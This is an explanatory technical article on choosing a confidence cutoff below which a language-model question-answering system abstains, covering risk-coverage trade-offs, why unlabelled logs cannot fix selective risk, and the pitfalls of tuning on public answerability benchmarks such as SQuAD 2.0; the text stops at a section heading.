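# Setting an Abstention Threshold Without Labelled Data: What Happens When a Cutoff Tuned on Public Question-Answering Benchmarks Is Used on Another Task

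## What is an abstention threshold, and how is it set when labels exist?

An abstention threshold is the minimum score an answer needs before a question-answering system will show it to the user. The system gives each answer it drafts a numerical score, and if the score is below the threshold, it abstains by replying "I don't know" instead. Researchers have studied this method since the 1950s, at first for pattern recognition, under the names "reject option" and "selective prediction". It is now also useful for language models, because their false answers are as fluent as their true ones.

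Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers employees' questions about its internal documents, such as travel rules, maintenance manuals and supplier contracts. A language model drafts each answer from the relevant pages, and the developers can compute a score for every draft. They need a cutoff on this score to decide which drafts the assistant shows, and they would tolerate one wrong answer in five among those shown. With a few hundred past questions whose draft answers were labelled right or wrong, they could find the cutoff in an afternoon, but they have no labels. A common workaround is proxy calibration, which means tuning the cutoff on a labelled public dataset (the source) and then using the same number on the company's questions (the target). It is easier to see what can go wrong with this after looking at how a team with labels uses them to set a cutoff.

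*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, distinguishes three reasons to withhold an answer: nobody could answer the question as posed, the particular model would probably get it wrong, or answering would conflict with human values, for instance by compromising someone's safety or privacy. The company's error limit applies to wrong answers from its own model, whatever the cause. Many public benchmarks instead mark which questions are unanswerable. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) treats avoiding wrong answers and identifying unanswerable questions as different goals, because a model can get a question wrong even when the text contains the answer.

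### Scores, coverage and risk

Any number can serve as a score if it tends to be higher when answering is safer. Five kinds are common.

- Answer probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its own answer, often averaged (as a logarithm) over the answer's tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time.
- Agreement between samples: the system draws several answers to the same question and measures how many of them mean the same thing. A mistake that the model repeats every time gets a high score.
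- Stated confidence: a second prompt asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, and the number in the reply is the score.
- P(True): a prompt shows the model a question with its proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability the model puts on "true" as the next word, relative to "false".
- A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the answer is right. Developers have to train it on answers somebody has already marked.

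The usual measure of how well a score separates right from wrong answers is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured the AUROC of answer probability in six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions and found values between 0.73 and 0.86. In the same experiments, on 36% of all items, the model gave a wrong answer with a score too high to be flagged.

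AUROC involves no threshold. Once a developer picks one, two other quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the answers it gives:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{answered}}.$$

Lowering the threshold can only raise coverage, and it usually raises selective risk too, because the added answers have lower scores. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and setting a threshold means choosing one point on it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

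### What a wrong answer costs

Which point to choose depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong answer costs $t$, and abstaining earns 0, for some $t$ between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected payoff from giving it is

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t.$$

So answering is better than abstaining exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. This is a version of Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases.

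The payoffs can represent ordinary losses, such as wasted time. Suppose a wrong answer from the company's assistant wastes 60 minutes of an employee's time, an abstention means 15 minutes of looking the matter up by hand, and a right answer wastes no time. Answering then wastes an average of $60(1-p)$ minutes, while abstaining always takes 15, so answering is better when $p$ is above 0.75. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), this approach makes sense only if abstaining carries a larger penalty than a right answer and a smaller one than a wrong answer.

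Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same rule to the scoring of language models. They give two equivalent forms, both of which award 1 point for a right answer. In the first, abstaining earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns 0. In the second, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L = t/(1-t)$ points, which is 3 points at $t = 0.75$. They point out that no single value of $t$ suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator.

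Averaging the payoff over all questions gives a formula for the utility of a whole system. Each answered question contributes $1-t$ if right and $-t$ if wrong, which works out as

$$\text{utility} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t).$$

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) both evaluate language models with this utility. The always-abstain policy, which never answers, has utility 0. A system scores below zero whenever its accuracy on the questions it answers is below $t$, so a badly placed threshold can do worse than never answering. In that case, higher coverage at the same accuracy increases the loss.

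Often nobody can say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to weigh a needless handover against a crash. They instead set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage within that limit. One can also set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both formulations have the same kind of solution as the one that weighs errors against abstentions, and that the three differ only in where the cutoff falls. The best policy is to answer when the expected error on a question is below the cutoff and abstain when it is above, with a possible coin toss for questions exactly at the cutoff.

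### Ten labelled questions

Suppose the company did get ten of its questions marked. Sorted by score, the drafts look like this:

| Score | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Six of the ten are right. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Three candidate thresholds give:

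| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |

If selective risk is limited to 20%, the developers should choose a threshold of 0.70, which meets the limit and allows twice as many answers as 0.90. Any threshold above 0.66 and up to 0.74 would work equally well, because no score lies between those two values.

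A stricter threshold can increase the risk. At a threshold of 0.85, the model answers four questions and gets one wrong, for a risk of 25%. The risk is lower at 0.70 because raising the threshold to 0.85 removes two right answers but keeps the wrong one, which the model gave with high confidence. With few labels, the risk often rises and falls like this as the threshold increases, so a developer should compute it at every candidate threshold and, among those that meet the risk limit, choose the one with the most coverage.

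A 20% error limit also differs from the cost rule at $t = 0.8$. At $t = 0.8$ the utility is 0.06 for the threshold of 0.90, 0.02 for 0.70, and −0.04 for 0.50, so the cost rule picks 0.90. The cost rule requires every answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right, whereas an error limit applies to the average, so near-certain answers can offset some doubtful ones. The proof by Franc and his co-authors shows that, in general, the highest expected error that the optimal policy accepts on a single question is never below the limit on the average, and is usually above it.

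Published work often uses another criterion, the fewest total mistakes. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), for example, sets thresholds for its baselines by trying every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on a held-out labelled set, counting the right answers withheld plus the wrong answers shown, and keeping the threshold with the smallest count. Minimising this count is equivalent to maximising right answers shown minus wrong answers shown, which is the cost rule at $t = 0.5$. On the ten questions, 0.70 and 0.50 tie at two mistakes each. A team that considers showing a wrong answer three times as bad as withholding a right one would get too low a threshold from this method, even with perfect labels.

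Ten labels are far too few. One error in six answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 58%, and that figure doesn't account for choosing the threshold on the same ten questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm addresses both problems. It sorts the labelled examples by score and runs a binary search over the possible cutoffs. At each one it computes an upper bound on the true error rate from the number of answers and mistakes, with an allowance for having tried several cutoffs. It looks for the loosest cutoff whose bound stays under the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used about 5,000 labelled images, a limit of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%. The system answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the same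 idea to question answering. It estimates the error rate at each threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and takes the most permissive threshold that still meets the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples and the later ones come from the same distribution. The photographs met this condition because Geifman and El-Yaniv split one dataset at random. Questions from a public benchmark and questions about a company's travel rules come from different distributions.

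### Ranking and calibration

The procedure in the ten-question example used only the marks and the order of the scores, so the scores did not need to be probabilities. Squaring every score would not change the order, the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve, and a threshold of 0.49 would select the same six questions that 0.70 did before. But a developer who kept the threshold at 0.70 after squaring would answer four questions and get one wrong. The risk would be 25%, over the limit, although the model's answers and their ranking had not changed.

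A score ranks well if right answers reliably score above wrong ones. It is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 80% of answers scoring 0.8 are right. A score can have either property without the other. Kamath and colleagues describe the distinction between ranking and calibration as one between relative and absolute confidence.

How a score ranks the answers determines which trade-offs between coverage and risk are available. In the example, a perfect ordering would have put all six right answers on top, allowing 60% coverage with no errors. The actual score allows 60% coverage with one error in six. No threshold can remove the mistake at 0.86 without also removing the right answers at 0.81 and 0.74, but a better score could rank that mistake below them. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, an open language model, answer 2,000 trivia questions and compared two ways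 of scoring the same draft answers, both adjusted on the same 500 labelled questions. With P(True) as the score, the system answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. With a separately trained answer checker, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. These figures pool two values of $t$, 0.65 and 0.85. The checker both raised coverage and lowered risk, which normally can't be done by moving the threshold on a single score.

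Calibration matters when a developer sets the threshold from what the score is supposed to mean instead of from labelled examples. Under the cost rule, a model should answer when its probability of being correct exceeds 0.75. A developer can apply that rule directly to a score only if the score is such a probability, and most raw scores are not. Moon tested the rule using P(True) on OLMo 3 7B, another open model, at $t = 0.75$, with 1 point for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Treating the raw score as a probability gave an average of −0.887 per question, far worse than never answering. Recalibration, which means fitting a map from raw scores to observed rates of being correct, used 2,540 labelled questions and raised the average to +0.036.

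Recalibration can hardly improve how well a score ranks answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that recalibration by an increasing function does little to close the gap to a perfect ordering, because it rarely changes the order of the answers. If the function preserves the order, then cutting the recalibrated score at 0.75 is the same as cutting the raw score at some other number, which the developer has found using the labels. Recalibrating and searching for a threshold therefore both use labelled answers to find out how often answers at a given score are right.

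### Why the marks are often missing

Someone who knows the right answer has to label each response as correct or incorrect. For a maintenance manual, that person is an engineer with other work to do, and there are hundreds of questions to get through. Employees' questions may contain medical or contractual details that the developers aren't allowed to read. Before a product launches, there are no past questions to label. After launch, the documents keep changing, so a correct answer about hotel allowances can become wrong when the travel policy is next revised.

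Even with a complete answer key, free-text replies still have to be compared with it. Moon checked three automatic graders against carefully adjudicated labels on 240 replies. Two language models agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of the replies, but a simpler program that matched replies against lists of accepted answers agreed on only 83.8%. That program's 16.2% disagreement rate is nearly as large as the 20% limit the company wanted to enforce. Public datasets come with an answer key, but within days of launch the company has only a growing log of questions and their scores.

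## Why can unlabelled questions not fix the threshold by themselves?

After a month, the company might have a log of 1,000 questions, each with a draft answer and a score. The developers can sort the log by score and calculate the coverage at any threshold. If 620 drafts score 0.7 or more, a threshold of 0.7 gives 62% coverage. With a log this size, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and it shrinks as the log grows.

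Selective risk depends on one more thing. Write $p(s)$ for the share of questions whose draft scores $s$, and $a(s)$ for the share of those drafts that are right. At a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{s \ge \tau} p(s), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{s \ge \tau} p(s)\,(1-a(s))}{\sum_{s \ge \tau} p(s)}.$$

The log gives the developers $p(s)$. To get $a(s)$, they need someone to mark the drafts.

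### Two tasks with identical scores

Suppose 400 drafts in the log score 0.9 and the other 600 score 0.5. Two different tasks could have produced this log. In task A, 90% of the drafts that score 0.9 are right, as are 50% of those that score 0.5. In task B, the figures are 60% and 40%.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 400 drafts at 0.9 | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong among the 600 drafts at 0.5 | 300 | 360 |
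| Selective risk if the system answers only the top group | 10% | 40% |
| Selective risk if it answers everything | 34% | 52% |

If the limit on selective risk is 15%, the system should answer the top group in task A and nothing in task B, where even the top group's risk is far over the limit. The company's 20% limit would lead to the same choices.

A rule that takes only scores as input gets the same input in both tasks, so it returns the same threshold. If that threshold is 0.9 or lower, the system breaks the limit in task B. If it is above 0.9, the system withholds 360 right answers in task A that it could have shown. Choosing the threshold at random doesn't help, because about 40% of the answers will be wrong in task B whichever part of the top group the system answers. A log of ten million questions wouldn't help either, because the two tasks would still have the same scores.

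A more sophisticated rule could also use the text of the questions and drafts, but this text can be identical in both tasks too. For example, suppose the assistant works from last year's travel rules. The company has task A if those rules are still in force. It has task B if it changed its hotel and mileage allowances in January and nobody uploaded the new version, because many confident drafts are then wrong. The log would be the same, word for word, in either case.

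Labels from a public benchmark don't show which task the company has either. Suppose that 90% of the benchmark answers scored 0.9 were right, and 50% of those scored 0.5, as in task A. To conclude that the company has task A, the developers must assume that answers with the same score are right equally often on the benchmark and on the company's questions, and they can't check that assumption with the log.

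### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They imagine a developer who knows everything about the source dataset, including the right answers, and exactly how often each input occurs in the target dataset. Even this developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if some assumption about how the two datasets differ leaves just one possibility for how the right answers in the target depend on the inputs.

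The proof resembles the two-task example. Suppose two possibilities remain, and the label probabilities for some inputs differ between them. Take a classifier that gives those inputs a label that is more likely under the second possibility than under the first. Its error rate is lower under the second possibility, but the developer's data are the same under both, so no calculation from those data can return the correct error rate in both cases. The theorem is about accuracy on all inputs, but the same argument applies to selective risk, which is the error rate on inputs that score above a cutoff.

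An assumption can make the problem solvable, but the answer then depends on which assumption the developer picks. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which two standard assumptions both fit the data. The first is that the probability of each label for a given input has stayed the same. The second is that some labels have become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. The two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. Garg and colleagues also propose an estimator that did well on many datasets, but they point out that it too must fail on some kinds of change.

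Earlier impossibility results concern learning a classifier for the target, but Garg and colleagues proved that measuring a classifier's accuracy there is, in general, just as hard. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The source examples are at the odd positions and are all labelled 0. The target examples are at the even positions, and their labels are either all 0 or all 1. A learner gets the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

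The points in this construction can be as close together as one likes, so a benchmark of questions about travel rules could look just like the company's log and still have a different error rate at every score. According to Ben-David and colleagues, resemblance is enough if at least one of the classifiers the learner considers also does well on both datasets. But checking that condition requires labels from the target.

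Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result about thresholds themselves in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, using a separate score cutoff for each label. They construct two targets that look identical without labels but need different cutoffs, and show that any label-free rule reliable enough for both must return needlessly large sets on one of them. Returning every label is always safe but useless, like always abstaining. In the two-task example, a rule that respects the 15% limit in both tasks must abstain on all 1,000 questions.

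An error detector trained only on the company's documents, which are correct text, may not work without marked answers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows, in a mathematical model, that a detector that learns only from correct statements typically can't recognise false ones, whereas a detector that also gets false statements labelled as such can. This result is about an abstract model of language, so a particular fact-checking program may still work well on a particular set of manuals, but the developers would need marked answers to find out.

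### A default value

Developers who have no labels still have to choose a threshold somehow. They might use a round number such as 0.5, look for a gap in the histogram of scores, or answer a fixed share of questions, such as the top 70%. On the two tasks, these rules give the following results. (To reach 70%, the system answers all 400 drafts at 0.9 and a random 300 of those at 0.5.)

| Rule | Answered | Selective risk, task A | Selective risk, task B |
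|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1,000 | 34% | 52% |
| Gap in the histogram | 400 | 10% | 40% |
| Top 70% | 700 | 27% | 49% |

Under the cost rule, 0.5 is the correct threshold only for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. It looks neutral because, if the score is calibrated, answers scoring above 0.5 are more likely right than wrong. Yet in task A, where the score is perfectly calibrated, the system still gets 34% of its answers wrong.

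A higher default cutoff is more cautious, but the error rate still varies with the task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports how Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option of a fixed question, performed on three tasks at the same two cutoffs. At 0.7, Jev was wrong on 5% of the judgments it kept when checking answers to exam-style questions, 21% when choosing the better of two responses, and 53% when rating single responses. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 lowered these error rates to 1%, 13% and 31%. At that cutoff, Jev kept 28% of the answer checks and 38% of the comparisons, but under 2% of the ratings.

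The right cutoff can differ even between translations of the same questions. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-6-luna the same 150 requests to a digital assistant in 51 languages and asked it to identify what the user wanted. The cutoff that kept the error rate within 5% was 0.52 in English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across all the languages. Some of that spread must be chance, because there were only 150 requests per language. At a cutoff of 0.9, the error rate on these requests never exceeded 8%. On a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another, the same cutoff gave an error rate of 29% in Urdu.

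### A gap in the histogram

If right answers mostly score high and wrong ones mostly score low, a histogram of all the scores may have two humps, and the valley between them is a natural place to cut. Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, automates this kind of choice. As *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes it, the method tries every cutoff $\tau$ and keeps the one that minimises

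$$\omega_0(\tau)\,\sigma_0^2(\tau) + \omega_1(\tau)\,\sigma_1^2(\tau),$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of scores on either side of the cutoff and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances within each side. In other words, it splits the scores into the two tightest groups it can find.

In the two-task example, Otsu's method puts the cutoff between 0.5 and 0.9, which is right for task A and wrong for task B. The method finds groups of similar scores, and the developer has to assume that one group contains the right answers. The humps in the score histogram could instead come from short and long answers, or from travel and maintenance questions. The method also returns a cutoff when the histogram has only one hump and so no groups to separate.

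Different methods can also find different gaps in the same scores. *Random Indexing for Image Change Detection* (2026) compares two ways of setting a cutoff on a score for whether each part of a scene changed between two dates. Otsu's method classified 91% of the image correctly, compared with 62% for a method that fits two bell curves to the scores. The second method did worse because many scores were almost exactly zero and formed a spike that no bell curve fits. Labelled images were needed to find out which method had worked.

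### A fixed share of the questions

Answering the 70% of questions with the highest scores means setting the threshold at the 30th percentile of the logged scores. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so unlike a default value, it still works if a software update rescales them. It also controls coverage. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, while a model is still working through a maths problem, whether its final answer will be right. They stopped the model whenever the estimate fell below a cutoff set at a percentile of the estimates on held-out problems. The share of problems on which the model abstained was within 1.2 percentage points of the intended share on average.

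Models that abstain at the same rate can still have very different error rates. When Davidov and colleagues had the small model Phi-3 abstain on 90% of problems, 1% of its remaining answers were wrong on a set of school problems and 36% on a set of olympiad problems. Asaria and colleagues found a similar difference between models on the same test. They trained models, without labels, to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest answer probabilities. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B both answered 19% of the test questions and got 38.5% and 17.9% of those wrong, respectively. The method also did not determine what share of questions to answer. For their comparison, Asaria and colleagues chose that share to match the coverage of a second method, which had used labels.

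The percentile can also come from error rates reported in earlier studies. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) sets its cutoff for flagging translations somewhere above the 98th percentile of scores, in line with previously reported hallucination rates. This amounts to borrowing labels from other datasets. Even the target task's exact error rate would not give the right percentile unless the score ranked the answers perfectly. In task A, 34% of drafts are wrong, but if the system withholds the lowest-scoring 34%, about 26% of the answers it shows are still wrong.

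Abstaining on a fixed share of questions makes sense when staff time is limited. Suppose the company has one employee who can look up 300 questions a month by hand. A threshold at the 30th percentile sends that person the 300 questions with the lowest scores, and the developers can set it from the log alone. To limit selective risk, they also need to know how often the answers are right.

The workload also stays at 300 only while the questions keep coming from the same distribution. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound that coverage should satisfy, with high probability, as long as the distribution stays the same, and treats a violation as a sign that it has changed. This method would detect a sudden rise in low-scoring questions, but it would miss a change from task A to task B, which leaves every score the same and raises the error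 rate in the top group from 10% to 40%.

Any rule that selects the highest-scoring questions to answer also assumes that higher scores mean better answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested this on 20 models. Each model answered 524 questions and chose, for each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Cacioli combined the two choices into a four-level score. Most models were more accurate on the 70% of answers with the highest scores than on all their answers. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy instead fell from 85% on all its answers to 79% on the top 70% and 11% on the top 10%. Its AUROC was 0.03, so reversing the score would have ranked its answers almost perfectly, at least for these questions and prompts. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 82% of its answers, and nearly 99% of those were right. Without labels,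 the withdrawals could be mistaken for a weak model's caution.

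## How do answerable and unanswerable benchmark questions stand in for missing labels?

In proxy calibration, developers often borrow labels from a public dataset that describe the questions rather than the answers. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but doesn't name it. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer in the paragraph, so developers know without reading the system's reply that a system relying on the paragraph should abstain.

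Labels that mark questions as answerable or unanswerable can be reused across models. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, whichever model is used, so any answer is a mistake. This lets the developers compare several models and scores without marking any replies. If they relied on labels of "right" and "wrong" instead, someone would have to mark the new answers each time the company switched models or reworded its prompt.

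There are a few exceptions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes questions about recent events and counts one as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among the models tested. A newer model might answer the same question correctly.

### The procedure

For the company's assistant, proxy calibration would go as follows:

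1. Choose a benchmark that resembles the target. The assistant answers from documents, so a dataset that pairs questions with passages, such as SQuAD 2.0, is a natural choice.
2. Draw a sample of answerable and unanswerable questions, often in equal numbers.
3. Run the model on the sample, with the prompt it will have in the product, and record a score for each question.
4. Choose a criterion for comparing thresholds.
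5. Compute the criterion at every candidate threshold and keep the best one.
6. Freeze that threshold and use it on the company's questions.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, give a typical example of steps 2 to 5. They drew 4,000 questions from each of four datasets, half of them unanswerable, and used 800 from each dataset to set the threshold. Their score measures how closely a model's internal activations resemble its average activations on unanswerable questions rather than answerable ones.

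### Four criteria, four thresholds

Suppose the company's developers draw 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. At a given threshold, the system withholds $u$ of the $N_U$ unanswerable questions, which is what it should do, and $a$ of the $N_A$ answerable ones, which is needless. Two common criteria are

$$F_1 = \frac{2u}{u + a + N_U}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u}{N_U} + \frac{N_A - a}{N_A}\right).$$

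F1 combines precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. Balanced accuracy averages the system's success rates on answerable and unanswerable questions. A developer can also cap one kind of mistake and minimize the other within that limit. With the invented results below, each criterion gives a different threshold.

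| Threshold | Unanswerable withheld | Answerable withheld | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.73 | Withholding at most 5% of answerable questions |
| 0.5 | 70 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Best balanced accuracy |
| 0.7 | 88 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Best F1 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 50 | 0.78 | 0.73 | Answering at most 5% of unanswerable questions |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the system withhold answers to 18 more unanswerable questions and 20 more answerable ones. Balanced accuracy falls, but F1 rises because its formula doesn't include the number of answerable questions that the system answers. F1 also depends on the mix of questions. With 25 unanswerable questions instead of 100, and the same scores, F1 would be highest at 0.5.

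Users get answers to 96 of the 100 answerable questions at a cutoff of 0.3, but only 50 at 0.9. The better cutoff depends on the company's costs, so it can't be determined from the benchmark.

Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. Lavi and colleagues take the one whose two error rates are closest to those of a perfect threshold, which would withhold answers to every unanswerable question and to no answerable one. In the table, that is 0.5. Another criterion, Youden's J, is the sum of the success rates on the two classes minus one, so it always selects the same threshold as balanced accuracy.

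In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried caps of 5% and 10% on answers to unanswerable questions. The caps also made their systems reject many correct answers, so for their main results they maximised answer quality over all questions instead.

Different criteria also favour different thresholds in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), which recognises replies that express uncertainty by setting a cutoff on their similarity to reference sentences. A cutoff of 0.75 gave the best F1, finding 85% of the uncertain sentences with no false alarms. A cutoff of 0.70 found 90%, but about one in ten of the sentences it flagged was a false alarm. A researcher who needed to find at least 90% would have chosen 0.70.

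All the criteria in the company's table count an answer to an answerable question as a success, even if the answer is wrong, so none of them measures whether wrong answers stay within the company's limit of one in five.

### Tuning on SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0's own F1 is a different measure, and it does account for whether answers are right. For an answerable question, it measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. For an unanswerable question, the system gets 1 for abstaining and 0 for any answer. The final score is the average over all questions.

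Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three models that estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a labelled development set, then applied it to a separate test set. The best model achieved an F1 of 66.3. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because about half of the test questions were unanswerable.

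The development and test questions were about different articles, but crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in both sets under the same instructions, and these questions made up nearly the same share of each set. Tuning on the development set was therefore ordinary tuning with labels from the target task, not proxy calibration.

The SQuAD 2.0 training set has a different mix, with one unanswerable question in three. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the tuned threshold did slightly better than taking the more probable option, and suggested the difference in mix as a possible reason. Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, adjusted for this difference by hand. Their system's default threshold of 0.5 suited the training set, and they raised it to 0.7 for the test set, which made the system abstain more often. They needed this adjustment even though all the questions came from the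 same dataset. The company doesn't know what share of its questions its documents can answer, so it wouldn't know how far to move the threshold, or in which direction.

### Where the unanswerable questions come from

For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers read a paragraph, saw existing answerable questions for inspiration, and wrote up to five questions that the paragraph did not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of these questions. Workers had swapped a name, number or date in 21 of them and used an antonym in 20. Seven turned out to be answerable, so 93 of the 100 labels were correct.

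A 7% labelling error rate can matter under a strict cap. Suppose 7 of 100 questions labelled unanswerable do have answers, and a model confidently gets all seven right. The benchmark counts seven mistakes. To keep answers to "unanswerable" questions within 5%, the developers would have to raise the threshold until the system withheld at least two of these correct answers.

Other datasets keep the question and change the passage. Natural Questions pairs real user questions with Wikipedia paragraphs. In the version Lavi and colleagues used, a program makes a question unanswerable by replacing its paragraph with a similar one from the same article that annotators had not marked as the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the program replaces one or more of those paragraphs with similar ones that lack the needed facts.

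A paragraph that annotators left unmarked may still contain the answer. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that their method had misclassified, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions, and judged that the dataset's label was wrong in 26 cases, 18 of them in Natural Questions. The overall rate is probably lower, because wrong labels are more common among a method's apparent errors than in the full dataset. Labels can be wrong much more often when a program writes the questions. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) found, in a check by three annotators, that 44% of the supposedly unanswerable questions from one earlier generator had answers in the text.

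SelfAware and KUQ ("Known Unknown Questions") contain questions without passages. According to *CtrlA* (2024), SelfAware has 1,032 unanswerable questions, on topics such as unsettled science, personal taste and philosophy, and 2,337 that can be answered from Wikipedia. One unanswerable question is whether people invented or discovered mathematics. KUQ's unanswerable questions include ones about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals, and its answerable questions come from sets of factual trivia.

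CREPE draws both its answerable and unanswerable questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption, which a good reply would point out.

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets and assembled a benchmark from 20, three of which they made by altering existing tests. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups:

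- The answer is unknown.
- The question has a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

For the three altered tests, which cover mathematics and science, they copied each problem and deleted everything before the final question from the copy. They then ran 20 models on the benchmark without setting a threshold. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset of unknown facts to almost none on a medical one. A developer who tuned a threshold on one of these datasets would therefore learn little about how the system handles the others. The missing-context group is closest to the company's problem, since employees will ask about rules that the documents don't mention.

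How unanswerable questions are made also affects how hard they are to detect. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same type of model with three kinds of unanswerable question. The model scored 67.6 F1 with the crowdworkers' questions, 83.0 with questions that a program had paired with another paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 with questions that a program had edited by rule.

Deleting the passage makes the task even easier. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's activations and found that they were almost perfect on empty passages whichever layer was used, so these results were little help in choosing the best layer. A classifier trained with empty passages was also worse at ranking real ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 was 0.923, compared with 0.947 for one trained with the original passages.

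### Telling the classes apart by their wording

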